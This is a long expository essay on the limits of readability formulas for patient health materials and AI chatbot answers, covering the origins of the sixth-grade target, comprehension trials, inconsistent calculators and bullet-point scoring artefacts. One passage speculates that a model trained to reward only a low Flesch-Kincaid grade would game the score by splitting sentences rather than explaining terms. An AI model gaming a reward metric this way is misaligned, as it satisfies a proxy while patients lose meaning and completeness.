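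Duffy and U'Ren concluded that a formula score is not a good guide for writers or a good standard to impose on them. They allowed that rewriting to a score can work if readers don't know a large share of the words, the sentences are extremely complex, and the task involves more than looking something up, as long as the writer doesn't write to the formula. An answer full of terms like "febrile" and "NPO" could well meet those conditions.

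A defender of Klare could fairly object that Duffy and U'Ren did not really follow his advice. They describe their method as following readable writing guidelines, but a rule that every sentence must have at most two phrases leaves little room for judgment, and a careful writer would not have put the soldiers on a highway. The experiments are therefore good evidence against rewriting by rule, but much weaker evidence about a skilled writer who uses a score as a rough check.

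The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Davison (1981) argued in *Readability* that when someone must revise a text to suit a particular reading level, the formulas will almost inevitably influence the changes. In *Place of Readability Formulas in Technical Communication*, Redish and Selzer go further and call the formulas counterproductive because they draw writers' attention to words and sentences and away from more important problems. They recommend testing documents on users instead.

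A change that improves a text's readability score can still fail with its readers. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas 7 Reasons to Avoid Them and What to Do Instead* (2019) describes how a team of writers revising a lease for low-income tenants changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money". The new heading scored better on every formula because it had three fewer syllables and more common words. Most of the team's other changes worked well with the tenants, but this one did not. Presumably anyone who has rented a home has come across the term "security deposit" but not "promise money". The writers found the mistake only because they tried out both versions at a community center.

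### What a shorter sentence can lose

Splitting sentences is the quickest way to improve a score, but Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, found that it can remove the links between ideas. They studied texts adapted for less skilled readers. The best adaptations came from people who wrote conscientiously and did not try to make the text fit a formula's level.

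Anderson and Davison give a short example: "I moved the switch. The lights went off." Perhaps moving the switch turned the lights off. Or perhaps the lights failed and the speaker moved the switch to get them back. The word "because" settles the matter, but it also joins the two sentences into one, and the formula penalizes that. The Flesch-Kincaid grade of the two short sentences is

0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × (8 ÷ 8) − 15.59 = −2.23

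and the grade of "The lights went off because I moved the switch" is

0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × (10 ÷ 9) − 15.59 = 1.03

So one "because" adds more than three grades. "I moved the switch because the lights went off" has the same words and the same grade as "The lights went off because I moved the switch", but it reverses cause and effect.

The passage about the Spanish soldiers has the same problem. In the original, they might congratulate themselves "on having thus escaped the dangers of an assault". The simplified text says that they might well have rejoiced, then reports the escape in a separate sentence. Most readers will infer that the escape was the reason for rejoicing, but the text no longer states it.

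Irwin and Pulver found that fifth- and eighth-graders understood causes and effects better when a conjunction linked them, even though it made the sentence longer. Weak readers benefited as much as strong ones. But Davison, Wilson and Hermon found that the weakest third of seventh-graders understood texts with long sentences less well than texts with short ones, while the rest understood both equally well. Younger children in Irwin and Pulver's study also had trouble when a sentence began with "because", and no readability formula measures the order of clauses.

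Some rewriting improves comprehension without improving the score. Beck and colleagues revised two stories from school readers to clarify what each pronoun referred to and how events were connected. The revised stories scored one grade harder on the Fry formula, yet both skilled and less skilled third-graders remembered more of the central events.

Charrow and Charrow (1979) tested two ways of rewriting the instructions that judges read to juries. Shortening the words and sentences, which improves readability scores, did not improve recall and sometimes made it worse. The other revision made the important points more prominent and matched the grammar to the meaning, and people recalled and paraphrased the instructions better. One original sentence says that negligence must "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury". The revised sentence says that the plaintiff "actually helped cause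 his own injury, through his own negligence". Both sentences have 17 words and 32 syllables (counting "actually" as four), so Flesch-Kincaid puts both at grade 13.3.

Cohesion is how clearly a text shows how its sentences and ideas connect. Its value depends on what the reader already knows. In the 1990s, Danielle McNamara and colleagues found that readers who knew little about a topic learned more from a text that spelled out the connections. Readers who knew a lot sometimes understood more deeply when the text left gaps, apparently because they had to fill them in themselves. A specialist and a newly diagnosed patient may need different versions of the same explanation, even if they read at the same grade level.

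Prior knowledge can also outweigh the style of the text. Sticht and colleagues showed that Navy personnel who scored high on a test of Navy knowledge could understand Navy texts five Flesch-Kincaid grades harder than low scorers could. Duffy and U'Ren lowered the grade level of texts by six grades through rewriting, but this hardly improved comprehension for most recruits.

Newer formulas try to take some of this into account. Crossley, Allen and McNamara (2011) used texts that writers had simplified by intuition for English learners to test an index that includes word overlap between sentences. The index identified the intended level (beginner, intermediate or advanced) better than traditional formulas did. This is evidence that the index matches how experienced writers simplify, but the comparison didn't measure whether learners understood the texts.

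### Asking a language model for a grade level

A language model told to write for sixth-graders, as Sriram and colleagues told ChatGPT to do, has the same task as a person adapting a text to reach a target score. Newer studies have controlled the reading level more precisely.

In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment Between User-Generated Ophthalmology Questions*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) wanted answers about as hard to read as the questions. They collected 400 real questions about eye problems from YouTube comments and used Flesch Reading Ease to sort them into basic, intermediate and higher bands, with "higher" being the hardest to read. Four language models answered every question under four kinds of instruction. Bulla and colleagues then checked whether each answer fell into the same band as its question. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for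 chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

| Instruction to the model | Gemini 3 | GPT 5.2 | GPT-OSS-20b | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of readability | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Judge the question's level from its wording | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Estimate the question's score from the formula | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Write at a level chosen by an outside calculator | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

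The outside calculator was an ordinary script that scored the question and added a short instruction about the education level to aim for. The model did not receive the formula, and the script did not score the answer or send it back for correction.

The models were much better at writing to a level than at working out which level to use. GPT 5.2's estimates of the questions' scores were off by 24 points on average and had almost no correlation with the calculated scores. But when a model chose a level by reading the question, its answer often matched that level. Gemini 3's answers agreed with its chosen levels at 0.94, although those levels were barely related to the ones the formula gave.

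This is strong evidence that a developer can easily control the score of a model's answers. The answers also stayed accurate, at least from the better models. GPT 5.2 was at least 99.5 percent accurate under every instruction. The accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, fell from 90 percent to 83.75 percent when it had to use the formula.

Completeness is a little more worrying. AI judges gave each answer 3 points for addressing every medical question in the comment, 2 for addressing some and 1 for addressing none. Under the calculator's instructions, the average for both GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 fell from 2.91 to 2.80. If no answer scored 1, the share of answers with something missing rose from 9 percent to 20 percent. The judges agreed only moderately with an ophthalmologist about completeness, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, leaving out a difficult point is an easy way to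 simplify an answer, and a readability score can't detect the omission.

The target itself is also questionable. Bulla and colleagues kept the comments exactly as people had typed them, and people on YouTube often leave out full stops. Suppose a worried person types 70 plain words, averaging 1.3 syllables, without a single full stop. The formula treats this as one enormous sentence:

206.835 − 1.015 × 70 − 84.6 × 1.3 = 25.8

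Any score under 30 goes into the hardest band, so the system would ask for a difficult answer even though the user may have trouble writing. Bulla and colleagues acknowledge that the score is less stable for short or ungrammatical text. They say they have shown "structural readability control rather than improved comprehension". They recommend that future studies test comprehension, recall and decisions directly, since no patient read the answers in theirs.

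Developers can also train a model to reach a target readability score. In 2023, Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer trained a model to write summaries at a requested readability. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that receive a higher reward. The reward increased as the summary's score got closer to the requested one.

Duffy and U'Ren's shorter sentences lowered the grade three times as much as their simpler words did, but it was the simpler words that helped the weaker readers. This suggests, but doesn't show, that a model rewarded only for a low Flesch-Kincaid grade would gain more reward by splitting sentences than by explaining terms. A developer could reduce that risk by also rewarding accuracy and completeness.

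The damage could be hard to notice because the result may look like good plain English. The instruction "Stop taking the tablets if you feel dizzy." has 8 words, 11 syllables and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 3.8. Splitting it into "Stop taking the tablets. You may feel dizzy." keeps both counts the same and lowers the grade to 2.2, but the instruction to stop then also applies to patients who feel well.

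## The dispute over formulas in patient education

Doctors' groups and government agencies tell people who write patient leaflets to aim for about a sixth-grade reading level. Researchers who score leaflets, websites or chatbot answers against that target usually find that most miss it. How much that should worry us depends on where the target came from and whether patients understand more when a text meets it.

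### Where the sixth grade came from

The argument for a low target is based on comparing patients' reading ability with the difficulty of the leaflets they receive. In an early example, *The gap between patient reading comprehension* (1990), researchers tested the reading comprehension of 151 adults at five primary care sites and scored the clinics' own leaflets and forms with a readability program. Patients at the public clinics read on average at a mid-sixth-grade level. Most of the leaflets scored between grades 11 and 14, and standard consent forms scored at college level.

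In 1992 the US National Cancer Institute brought together 30 specialists to advise on the problem. Their report, the National Work Group on Literacy and Health's *Communicating with Patients Who Have Limited Literacy Skills* (1998), is the clearest primary source for the low target. The group relied heavily on a 1993 government survey of 26,000 adults, which put about a quarter of the population at the lowest level of literacy. The average American read at grade 8 or 9, and the average person on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, at about grade 5. The group therefore called grade 5 "an appropriate goal" for most health materials for the public, and warned that even this would be too hard for up to a quarter of the public.

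The group cited research showing that readers at every level prefer simple materials and understand them better. But it acknowledged that nobody had established whether low-literacy materials improve patients' health, and it asked for studies to find out.

Barry Weiss, the physician who handled correspondence about that report, also wrote the American Medical Association's (AMA's) manual for clinicians. The AMA and its foundation issued it as part of a kit that *State of the Art and Science* (2003) describes as new. The 2007 edition, *Health literacy and patient safety*, gives the well-known rule as one line in a checklist: "Write at or below the 6th-grade level." Its brief justification is that the average adult reads at about grade 8, so most people should be able to read a text at grade 5 or 6. It advises practices with many weak readers to aim for grades 3 to 5. Weiss cites no study there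 showing that patients understand a grade 6 text better than a grade 8 one.

He also warns that Flesch-Kincaid, the formula he suggests using, will give a grade level to a string of x's and doesn't account for whether the reader knows the vocabulary. He tells clinicians to try their handouts on patients, ideally weak readers, and to ask them, "From this, can you tell me what you are supposed to do?" People who repeat the rule tend to leave out this advice. By 2005, *Health Literacy*, a review for family doctors, recommended a sixth-grade level or lower "for optimal comprehension and compliance", which is much more confident than anything the 1998 group wrote.

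The NIH has raised its recommended reading level for health materials over time. *How to Write Easy-to-Read Health Materials*, a page on MedlinePlus, the NIH's health website for the public, recommended grades 4 to 6 in 2008 and grades 6 to 7 by 2012. A later version recommends grade 7 or 8. None of the three versions gives a reason for its recommendation.

Other organizations have chosen different thresholds. The US Food and Drug Administration recommended grade 8 in 2001, as Giles (2026) notes in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice*. England's health service recommends between grades 6 and 9. The UK's Patient Information Forum, in its *Reading age position statement* (2025), asks for a reading age of 9 to 11, or roughly grades 4 and 5. Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024), in *The Readability Study*, examined several such thresholds and concluded that the reasons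 for choosing them were not transparent.

Subtracting a patient's grade on a reading test from a leaflet's formula grade also makes sense only if someone who reads at grade 6 understands grade 6 texts and fails on harder ones. The Navy trainees described earlier coped well with a module two grades above their reading level. Researchers can find out whether a lower grade helps patients only by giving them texts at different grades and comparing the results.

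### Trials in which simpler text helped

Some trials support the target. Overland and colleagues randomly gave 85 people with diabetes an information text at grade 6, 9 or 11. According to *Patient Education Materials*, a 2012 article, 60 percent of the grade 6 group understood it without help, compared with 21 percent at grade 9 and 19 percent at grade 11. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 17, 6 and 5 people. The trial was small, but the difference was very large, and almost all of it was between grades 6 and 9. The same article cites a study in a private dermatology practice, where patients understood a pamphlet on allergic rashes better after Baker and colleagues lowered its reading level from grade 11 to grade 7.

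*Making written health information easier to read*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, found that university-educated readers learned more from an easier version of a diabetes leaflet and strongly preferred it. Adults in literacy classes, the people an easier version would be written for, learned only slightly more from it and had no clear preference. The author attributed this weaker result partly to flaws in the second study.

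In much of the favorable evidence, researchers changed other things along with the grade level. Mac and colleagues give several examples. Benatar and colleagues found that people understood a grade 10 consent form better than a grade 12 one, but the grade 10 form also had different content and added diagrams and tables. Davis and colleagues' easier vaccine pamphlet was much shorter than the original and had instructional pictures. Choudhry and colleagues found that patients made fewer phone calls and fewer were readmitted after a hospital simplified its discharge summaries, but the researchers had not randomly assigned patients to the two kinds of summary, so something else at the hospital may have changed too.

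Weiss's own example of good rewriting has the same problem. He cut a 274-word handout on strep throat, written at a grade 10 reading level, to 43 words at a grade 6 level. The short version is three bullet points about taking the pills, and I doubt many patients would prefer the original. But the shorter words are only one of the changes, and perhaps the least important. The short version also drops the sentence telling patients allergic to penicillin that they can take something else.

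### Changing only the grade

Mac and colleagues wanted to know the effect of reading grade by itself. They took text on sciatica and knee osteoarthritis from UpToDate, a respected medical reference, and adjusted it to grade 14 by the SMOG formula. Then they revised it down in steps to grades 12, 10 and 8 by shortening sentences, replacing long words and adding some bullet points. They kept the key messages, tone and length the same and added no pictures.

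These are big changes in the text. Under the SMOG equation, a grade 14 text averages about 3.6 words of three or more syllables per sentence, and a grade 8 text averages about 0.7.

In 2023 they randomly assigned 2,235 Australian adults to one of the four levels. Everybody read about both conditions and then answered 14 questions.

| Average result | Grade 8 | Grade 10 | Grade 12 | Grade 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
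| Knowledge (out of 14) | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| How easy it felt to read (out of 7) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Useful, would pass on to a friend (out of 5) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trustworthiness (out of 10) | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Readers of the grade 8 text learned no more than readers of the grade 14 text, and they barely felt it was easier. The study was large enough for this null result to be informative. After adjustment for age, education and prior knowledge, the grade 14 group scored 0.08 points below the grade 8 group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 below to 0.19 above. Lowering the text by six grades therefore probably improved scores by no more than about a third of a question. The gap between people with low and high health literacy was about 2.1 points, six times as large.

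The questions could also detect some learning. Eight of the 14 were asked both before and after the reading, and the average number of those eight answered correctly rose from 3.3 to about 4.5.

Supporters of the sixth-grade rule have some good replies. Mac and colleagues recruited their participants from a market research panel. Of these, 47 percent had a degree, and most had no particular reason to care about sciatica, whereas Overland's readers had the disease they were reading about. Mac and colleagues also tested no text below grade 8, and they acknowledge that texts at grade 5 or 6 might do better.

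I find the last reply less convincing than it sounds. Mac and colleagues point out that Flesch-Kincaid can give grades two or three levels too low. If so, their easiest text would have scored about grade 5 or 6 on the formula in Weiss's manual, which is the level the AMA asks for. And 631 of the participants did badly on a practical test of reading a medicine label, but they also scored about the same at all four levels. That isn't the same as testing people who struggle to read at all, few of whom would join an online panel. For them, Overland's trial is still the better evidence, though it is thin.

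Both results could be right. Mac and colleagues replaced long words whether or not readers found them hard, and some long words are easy. "Exercise" has three syllables and raises a SMOG grade, but nearly everyone knows the word. The 2,235 participants may already have known most of the words that the rewriting removed.

### What the formulas are good for

Readability formulas remain popular in hospitals largely because they are free and take seconds to use, and comprehension trials have little to do with it. Bulla and colleagues, who used the formulas to steer chatbots, defend them as transparent, reproducible and stable, but concede that none is a gold standard for comprehension.

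Readability formulas can also pick out text that is plainly unsuitable. A college-level consent form in a clinic whose patients read at grade 6 is a problem even if the formula is off by three grades. Formulas can also flag documents that are meant to be simple, such as Easy Read documents for people with intellectual disabilities. According to *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, a 2026 review, Buell and colleagues found that existing Easy Read health documents had an average reading age of 13 to 14, whereas recent research suggests a reading age of 8. The formula ignores any help from the pictures, but the scores are still a reason to review those documents.

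A target can also change what an organization produces. Schoof and Wallace (2014), in *Readability of American Academy of Family Physicians Patient Education Materials*, found that 5 percent of the academy's English handouts were at or below grade 6 in 2004, and 59 percent in 2012. More than half of the Patient Information Forum's members who answered a 2022 survey used a readability tool, and one benefit they named was having something to show reviewers. A score probably helps a writer persuade a consultant to change a paragraph.

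*Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, suggests a sensible use for the formulas. Writers should circle long words and sentences and ask whether readers will find them hard, then do the same for short words and sentences that look difficult. This lets writers use the formula's inputs for editing without relying on the grade it gives.

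### What a low grade hides

Robert Gordon applied the Dale-Chall and Fry formulas to Plato's *Parmenides*, one of the hardest dialogues in Greek philosophy, and got scores between grades 4 and 8. Giles cites this example from Redish, who used it to argue that formulas can't show whether a text suits its audience.

A wrong number in a health text can leave its grade unchanged, just as swapping "positive" for "negative" did. Weiss's strep throat handout would score the same if it told patients to take the medicine for 2 days instead of 10. Formulas don't count pictures either, which can matter more than the words. The American Medical Association manual cites a study in which people recalled 85 percent of the information when it came with simple pictures and 14 percent when it didn't. In another study, patients given wound care instructions with cartoons answered correctly 46 percent of the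 time three days later, compared with 6 percent for those given only text.

People who know all this can still treat the grade as a fact about readers. Burghall, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do "Dr. Google" and "Professor YouTube" Answer Health Questions*, write that a grade of five "indicates that the average fifth grader can understand the material", which no formula supports. The Sydney Health Literacy Lab, where Mac and several of her colleagues work, tested its own plain-language editing software in a randomized trial, reported in *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality*. The trial's main outcome was the text's SMOG grade, not patients' understanding.

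The National Cancer Institute had warned in *Clear and Simple* (1994), its guide to writing for weak readers, that readability formulas "do not measure the reader's level of comprehension." The chapter containing this warning, *Step 3*, quotes a writer who simplified a leaflet until it felt right, found that it scored at grade 6, and simplified it again until it reached grade 4. Test readers still failed to understand one or two of the concepts.

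Jeanne McGee goes further in *Toolkit Part 7*, which she wrote for the agency that runs Medicare. One of her four reasons for caution is that imposing a grade level can do harm. Leaving out information, as when the penicillin allergy disappeared from the strep throat handout, could cause that kind of harm.

### One page, one formula, many grades

A formula should at least give the same answer every time. The equation does, but the software often doesn't.

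The Sydney lab used eight readability calculators to score ten pages linked from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as diabetes and COVID-19. *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas* reports that scores for the same page, using the same formula, differed by up to 12.9 grades between calculators, about the distance from first grade to university.

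Most of the trouble probably comes from deciding where a sentence ends. Consider "Dr. Lopez will call you at 9 a.m. to explain the results of your kidney test." It has 16 words and 22 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is

0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × (22 ÷ 16) − 15.59 = 6.9

A program that treats every period as the end of a sentence finds four sentences of four words on average:

0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × (22 ÷ 16) − 15.59 = 2.2

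Lists cause the opposite error. Weiss's three bullet points score at about grade 5.6 when a program counts them as three sentences. Without the final periods, which people often leave out of lists, a program might count all 43 words as one sentence and return grade 16.8. The AMA recommends bullet points, so a writer who follows that advice could end up with a score above the grade level it also recommends.

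The usual remedy is to clean the text first. MedlinePlus tells writers to delete headings, sentence fragments, many lists, and any period that doesn't end a sentence. When the Sydney researchers prepared their pages similarly, the spread between calculators shrank to about 2.1 grades. But cleaning removed more than a fifth of the text from five of the ten pages, so those scores were based on versions that patients won't see.

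They also calculated the grades by hand for comparison. Only three of the 16 combinations of calculator and formula agreed well with the hand scores: Flesch-Kincaid in Microsoft Word, and SMOG in Readability Studio and in the lab's own editor. One popular website's scores for the Automated Readability Index ranged from about seven grades too low to six too high. Ten pages is a small sample, and the lab was partly evaluating its own tool, but a large sample isn't needed to detect errors of that size.

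Even on cleaned text, a spread of two grades can change whether a leaflet meets a cutoff. A hospital's grade 7 leaflet could pass or fail depending on which website calculated its score.

### Checklists

*Evaluating Online and Offline Health Information* describes the view of Garner and colleagues, who divided the reader's task into finishing a text, understanding it, and responding to it. On this view, readability formulas concern only the first step. Plain-language checklists, in which a person reads the document and scores it on a list of features, are meant to assess the other two.

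| Checklist | Items | Points per item | How the developers interpret the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability Assessment of Materials (SAM) | 22, in six groups | 0, 1 or 2 | 40% or more is adequate, 70% or more is superior |
| Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), print version | 17 on understandability, 7 on actionability | 0 or 1 | Above 70% is acceptable, for each part separately |
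| CDC Clear Communication Index | 20, in four parts | 0 or 1 | 90% or more passes |

The totals are all percentages of the points available, leaving out items that don't apply.

The SAM comes from Doak, Doak and Root's *Teaching Patients with Low Literacy Skills* (1996). Its 22 items cover content, reading demands, graphics, layout, motivation and cultural fit. One item is grade level, with full marks for grade 5 or below and none for grade 9 or above. A leaflet at grade 14 therefore loses only 2 of the 44 points for its grade level, and could still rate as superior. The Doaks had 172 health care providers help validate the SAM by judging whether it was sound.

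PEMAT items include whether the text uses everyday language, whether it makes readers do calculations, and whether it names at least one thing they can do. Usually two people score each document separately and settle their differences. If two of the 17 understandability items don't apply and the raters agree that a leaflet has 10 of the other 15 features, it scores 67 percent, below the 70 percent needed to pass. One more feature would raise its score to 73 percent. Burghall and colleagues found an average of 67 percent for online material about children's kidney transplants, so a single item can decide whether a document passes. The 70 percent threshold is a convention, much like grade 6, and has no empirical basis according to *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring*.

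The PEMAT checklist can still find problems that a formula can't. The Google results that Burghall and colleagues assessed averaged only 39 percent for actionability, meaning that most didn't tell families clearly what to do. Clinicians on the team also judged only 18 percent of the results factually complete, a problem that neither the PEMAT nor a formula would detect.

The CDC's index is the strictest about numbers and risks, with separate parts for each. A page without numbers, risks or advice on behavior is scored only on the 11 core items and needs at least 10 out of 11 to pass. The CDC chose the items from research on communication, so the evidence behind them mostly concerns single features, such as putting the main message first, rather than the total score. The Center for Health Care Strategies fact sheet *Improving Written Communication to Promote Health Literacy* (2024) lists the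 index and the PEMAT beside Flesch-Kincaid under "Tools to Assess the Reading Level of Health Information", although neither the index nor the PEMAT assesses reading level.

The PEMAT is the checklist whose developers most directly compared its scores with readers' understanding. Sarah Shoemaker, Michael Wolf and Cindy Brach published it in 2014 after four rounds of testing with untrained raters. Agreement between raters on the final version was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.57. They also gave materials to 47 members of the public, who answered 76 percent of the questions correctly for materials with high actionability scores and 63 percent for those with low scores. The understandability scores had no relationship with how well people did.

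In the same study, grade level predicted understanding, but the checklist's understandability score did not. People did worse on materials with higher grade levels, and the correlation was strong. The study can't settle much with forty-seven readers and a handful of leaflets, and a correlation across different leaflets doesn't mean that rewriting them would help, as Mac and colleagues' trial showed. But anyone who wants to replace the formulas with a checklist still has to account for this result.

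## What goes wrong when formulas are applied to AI answers

Researchers who study chatbots have largely carried over the method they used for leaflets. They collect questions that patients ask, put them to one or more chatbots, paste the answers into an online readability calculator and compare the grade levels with a sixth- or eighth-grade target. If the grade levels are above the target, they conclude that the public will struggle with the answers.

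### The standard study

In *Evaluating readability of AI-generated pediatric dental education materials*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots ten questions that parents ask about children's teeth, such as whether small black spots are cavities. They asked each question once, in February 2026, and scored the 60 answers with six readability formulas. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest average Flesch-Kincaid grade, at 7.5, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 8.6. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-Max scored between 11 and 12, Kimi K2.5 scored 14.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 31.1, which would literally mean 31 years of schooling. No parents read the answers, but the researchers concluded that AI-generated materials "remain too difficult for the average reader".

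In *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, Pu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 33 questions about children's anesthesia. The answers' average reading grade levels ranged from 8.7 for ChatGPT-5 to 12.5 for Perplexity. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they used readability formulas instead of testing lay readers, but they still call for "independent readability certifications" before chatbot answers reach patients.

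It would be hard to certify a chatbot's readability, because the same chatbot can get very different grades in different studies. *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes* and *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, which is about postpartum depression, cover the same four chatbots and six formulas.

| Chatbot | Flesch-Kincaid grade, gestational diabetes | Flesch-Kincaid grade, postpartum depression |
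|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 | 13.8 |

ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek scored five grade levels higher on postpartum depression, while the scores for Gemini and Claude barely changed. A harder topic would presumably have raised all four scores. The cause could also be the wording of the questions, the way the researchers prepared the text, or an unannounced change to the product.

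Reading grades also varied for a newer version, ChatGPT 5.5. Its answers had a median grade of 8.1 on a wrist injury in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, and 13.0 on fibrous dysplasia, a bone disorder, in *Quality, transparency, and readability of artificial intelligence chatbot responses*. Even within one study, *Physician Perspectives on ChatGPT-4o as a Patient Resource for Abdominal Cancer Surgeries*, ChatGPT-4o's answers ranged from grade 10.8, on surgical wounds that reopen, to 18.1, on who can have surgery for pancreatic cancer.

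### Nobody asked the patients

Other studies give a chatbot an existing leaflet to simplify. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 31 such studies from a search that ended in May 2025. All 31 used readability formulas, and 23 used Flesch-Kincaid. In six, health professionals or members of the research team judged whether the new text was understandable. None of the 31 tested the new text on lay readers. Krenn and colleagues call this the review's most significant finding and argue that experts can't reliably predict what lay people will understand.

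A table in the review also looks like direct evidence against the formulas. In the four studies that compared readability scores, accuracy and experts' judgments, at least one readability score improved in 24 of 25 analyses, but the table lists the simplified text as understandable in only 5 of 16.

The figure of 5 in 16 is misleading. Nine of the 16 analyses come from *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models* (2025). Will, Gupta and colleagues told ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to translate 60 web pages on heart disease, cancer and stroke to a fifth-grade level, and a team member scored every version with the understandability part of the PEMAT checklist. All nine sets of rewritten pages averaged at least 74.7 percent, above the usual pass mark of 70. The review nevertheless classifies six of the nine as not understandable, and these are the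 six whose score did not change significantly. It classifies ChatGPT's cancer pages as understandable, although their score fell from 81.3 to 76.5.

In Will and colleagues' study, the average grade of the pages fell from 10.1 to 7.6 with ChatGPT, 6.6 with Gemini and 5.6 with Claude. Scores on the checklist, which also covers things such as organization and layout, mostly stayed about the same.

### Five bullet points

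Chatbots often answer in lists, which can wreck a readability score, as with the strep throat handout. Suppose a parent asks how to look after a small child's teeth and gets this answer:

- Book a dentist visit before your baby's first birthday
- Brush your toddler's teeth twice a day with fluoride
- Use a smear of toothpaste until the third birthday
- Later, use an amount the size of a pea
- Offer water instead of sugary drinks between main meals

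Each bullet point has nine words, and the list has 63 syllables in 45 words, or 1.4 per word. None of the bullet points ends with a period. A calculator that looks for periods will read the whole list as one sentence of 45 words:

0.39 × 45 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59 = 17.55 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 18.48

If it treats each bullet point as a sentence, the average is nine words:

0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59 = 3.51 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 4.44

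The same 45-word list scores about grade 18.5 or grade 4.4, depending on how the software handles line breaks. The size of the error also depends on the formula. Coleman-Liau gives sentence length much less weight, so its grade for this list would change by only 2.6.

Formatting probably explains the grade of 31.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Xiong and colleagues pasted every answer into the calculator exactly as the chatbot returned it, with headings, bullet points and line breaks. Claude's ten grades had a range of 96, so at least one answer must have scored around 100. Its answers averaged 300 words, and a calculator that found only one sentence in an answer of that length would give it a grade of about 120. Xiong and colleagues think a formatting artefact is the most plausible explanation for the most extreme score, but they still rank Claude's answers as the least readable.

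Claude's answers were 20 grades harder than GPT-5 Mini's by Flesch-Kincaid, but only 1.2 grades harder by Coleman-Liau. Claude's words were probably somewhat longer, but most of the 20 grades must come from missing periods. Kimi K2.5's answers were 3.7 grades harder than GPT-5 Mini's by Flesch-Kincaid and 1.8 grades easier by Coleman-Liau.

Before applying the formulas, Pu and colleagues removed tables, citations and long web addresses, and rewrote each bullet point as a complete sentence with a period. Their five chatbots all averaged grade 12.5 or lower, and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary) was 1.6 to 2.6 grades for each chatbot, compared with 27 for Claude Haiku. The questions and chatbots were different, so we can't attribute the whole difference to cleaning, but grades above 30 are very unlikely once every list item ends in a period.

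Cleaning the answers has drawbacks, though. Pu and colleagues edited the answers inside the calculator's window and could not save the result, so nobody can check the text they scored. The edited text also differed from what a parent would see. A parent looking for one instruction may well find it faster in a list than in a paragraph, and cleaning removes that advantage before the formula is applied.

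Some researchers use two readability calculators in case one is faulty, as in *Readability, reliability and quality of responses generated by ChatGPT, gemini, and perplexity*, a study of AI answers to questions about pain. This is sensible because different calculators' scores for ordinary leaflets vary so much, but it won't help if both ignore line breaks.

### When the formulas pick different winners

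Different readability formulas may give opposite results in the same study. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared two language models, Mistral-Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, with people who had rewritten the same biomedical abstracts in plain language. The study ran each model at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The table gives each model's better score of the two.

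| Formula | People | Mistral | Qwen | Easier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 12.70 | 11.81 | 11.45 | Models |
| SMOG | 14.18 | 13.46 | 13.05 | Models |
| Automated Readability Index | 14.50 | 13.66 | 13.54 | Models |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 39.77 | 42.11 | 43.83 | Models |
| Gunning Fog | 12.95 | 14.04 | 13.44 | People |
| Dale-Chall | 9.40 | 12.30 | 12.39 | People |

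Whether the models appear to write more simply than people depends on the formula used. Their writing scores about one grade easier than people's on Flesch-Kincaid but about three grades harder on Dale-Chall.

The models' lead on Flesch-Kincaid comes from shorter sentences. People averaged 23.4 words per sentence and the models a little over 20. Three fewer words per sentence lower the grade by about 1.2, which is roughly the whole lead, so the models' words can't have been noticeably shorter. On Dale-Chall, which depends mostly on a list of familiar words, people scored better than the models. Githinji and colleagues attribute this reversal to the list, and conclude that the models are good at simplifying sentences but have trouble with vocabulary.

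That explanation fits the grades but not another figure in the same study. Githinji and colleagues report that 60.55 percent of the words in the human texts were difficult, against about 50 percent in the models' texts. If that percentage were right, the Dale-Chall equation would put the human texts at grade 14.4, not 9.4. The human texts were longer, so 60.55 may be a count of difficult words rather than a percentage. Until someone resolves this, the study is good evidence that formulas can disagree about whether humans or models write more simply, but weak evidence for either answer.

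A count of four formulas against two doesn't settle the question either, because the four that favor the models use much the same inputs. Only testing with readers could settle it, and the study by Githinji and colleagues did not include any.

### English formulas for Chinese answers

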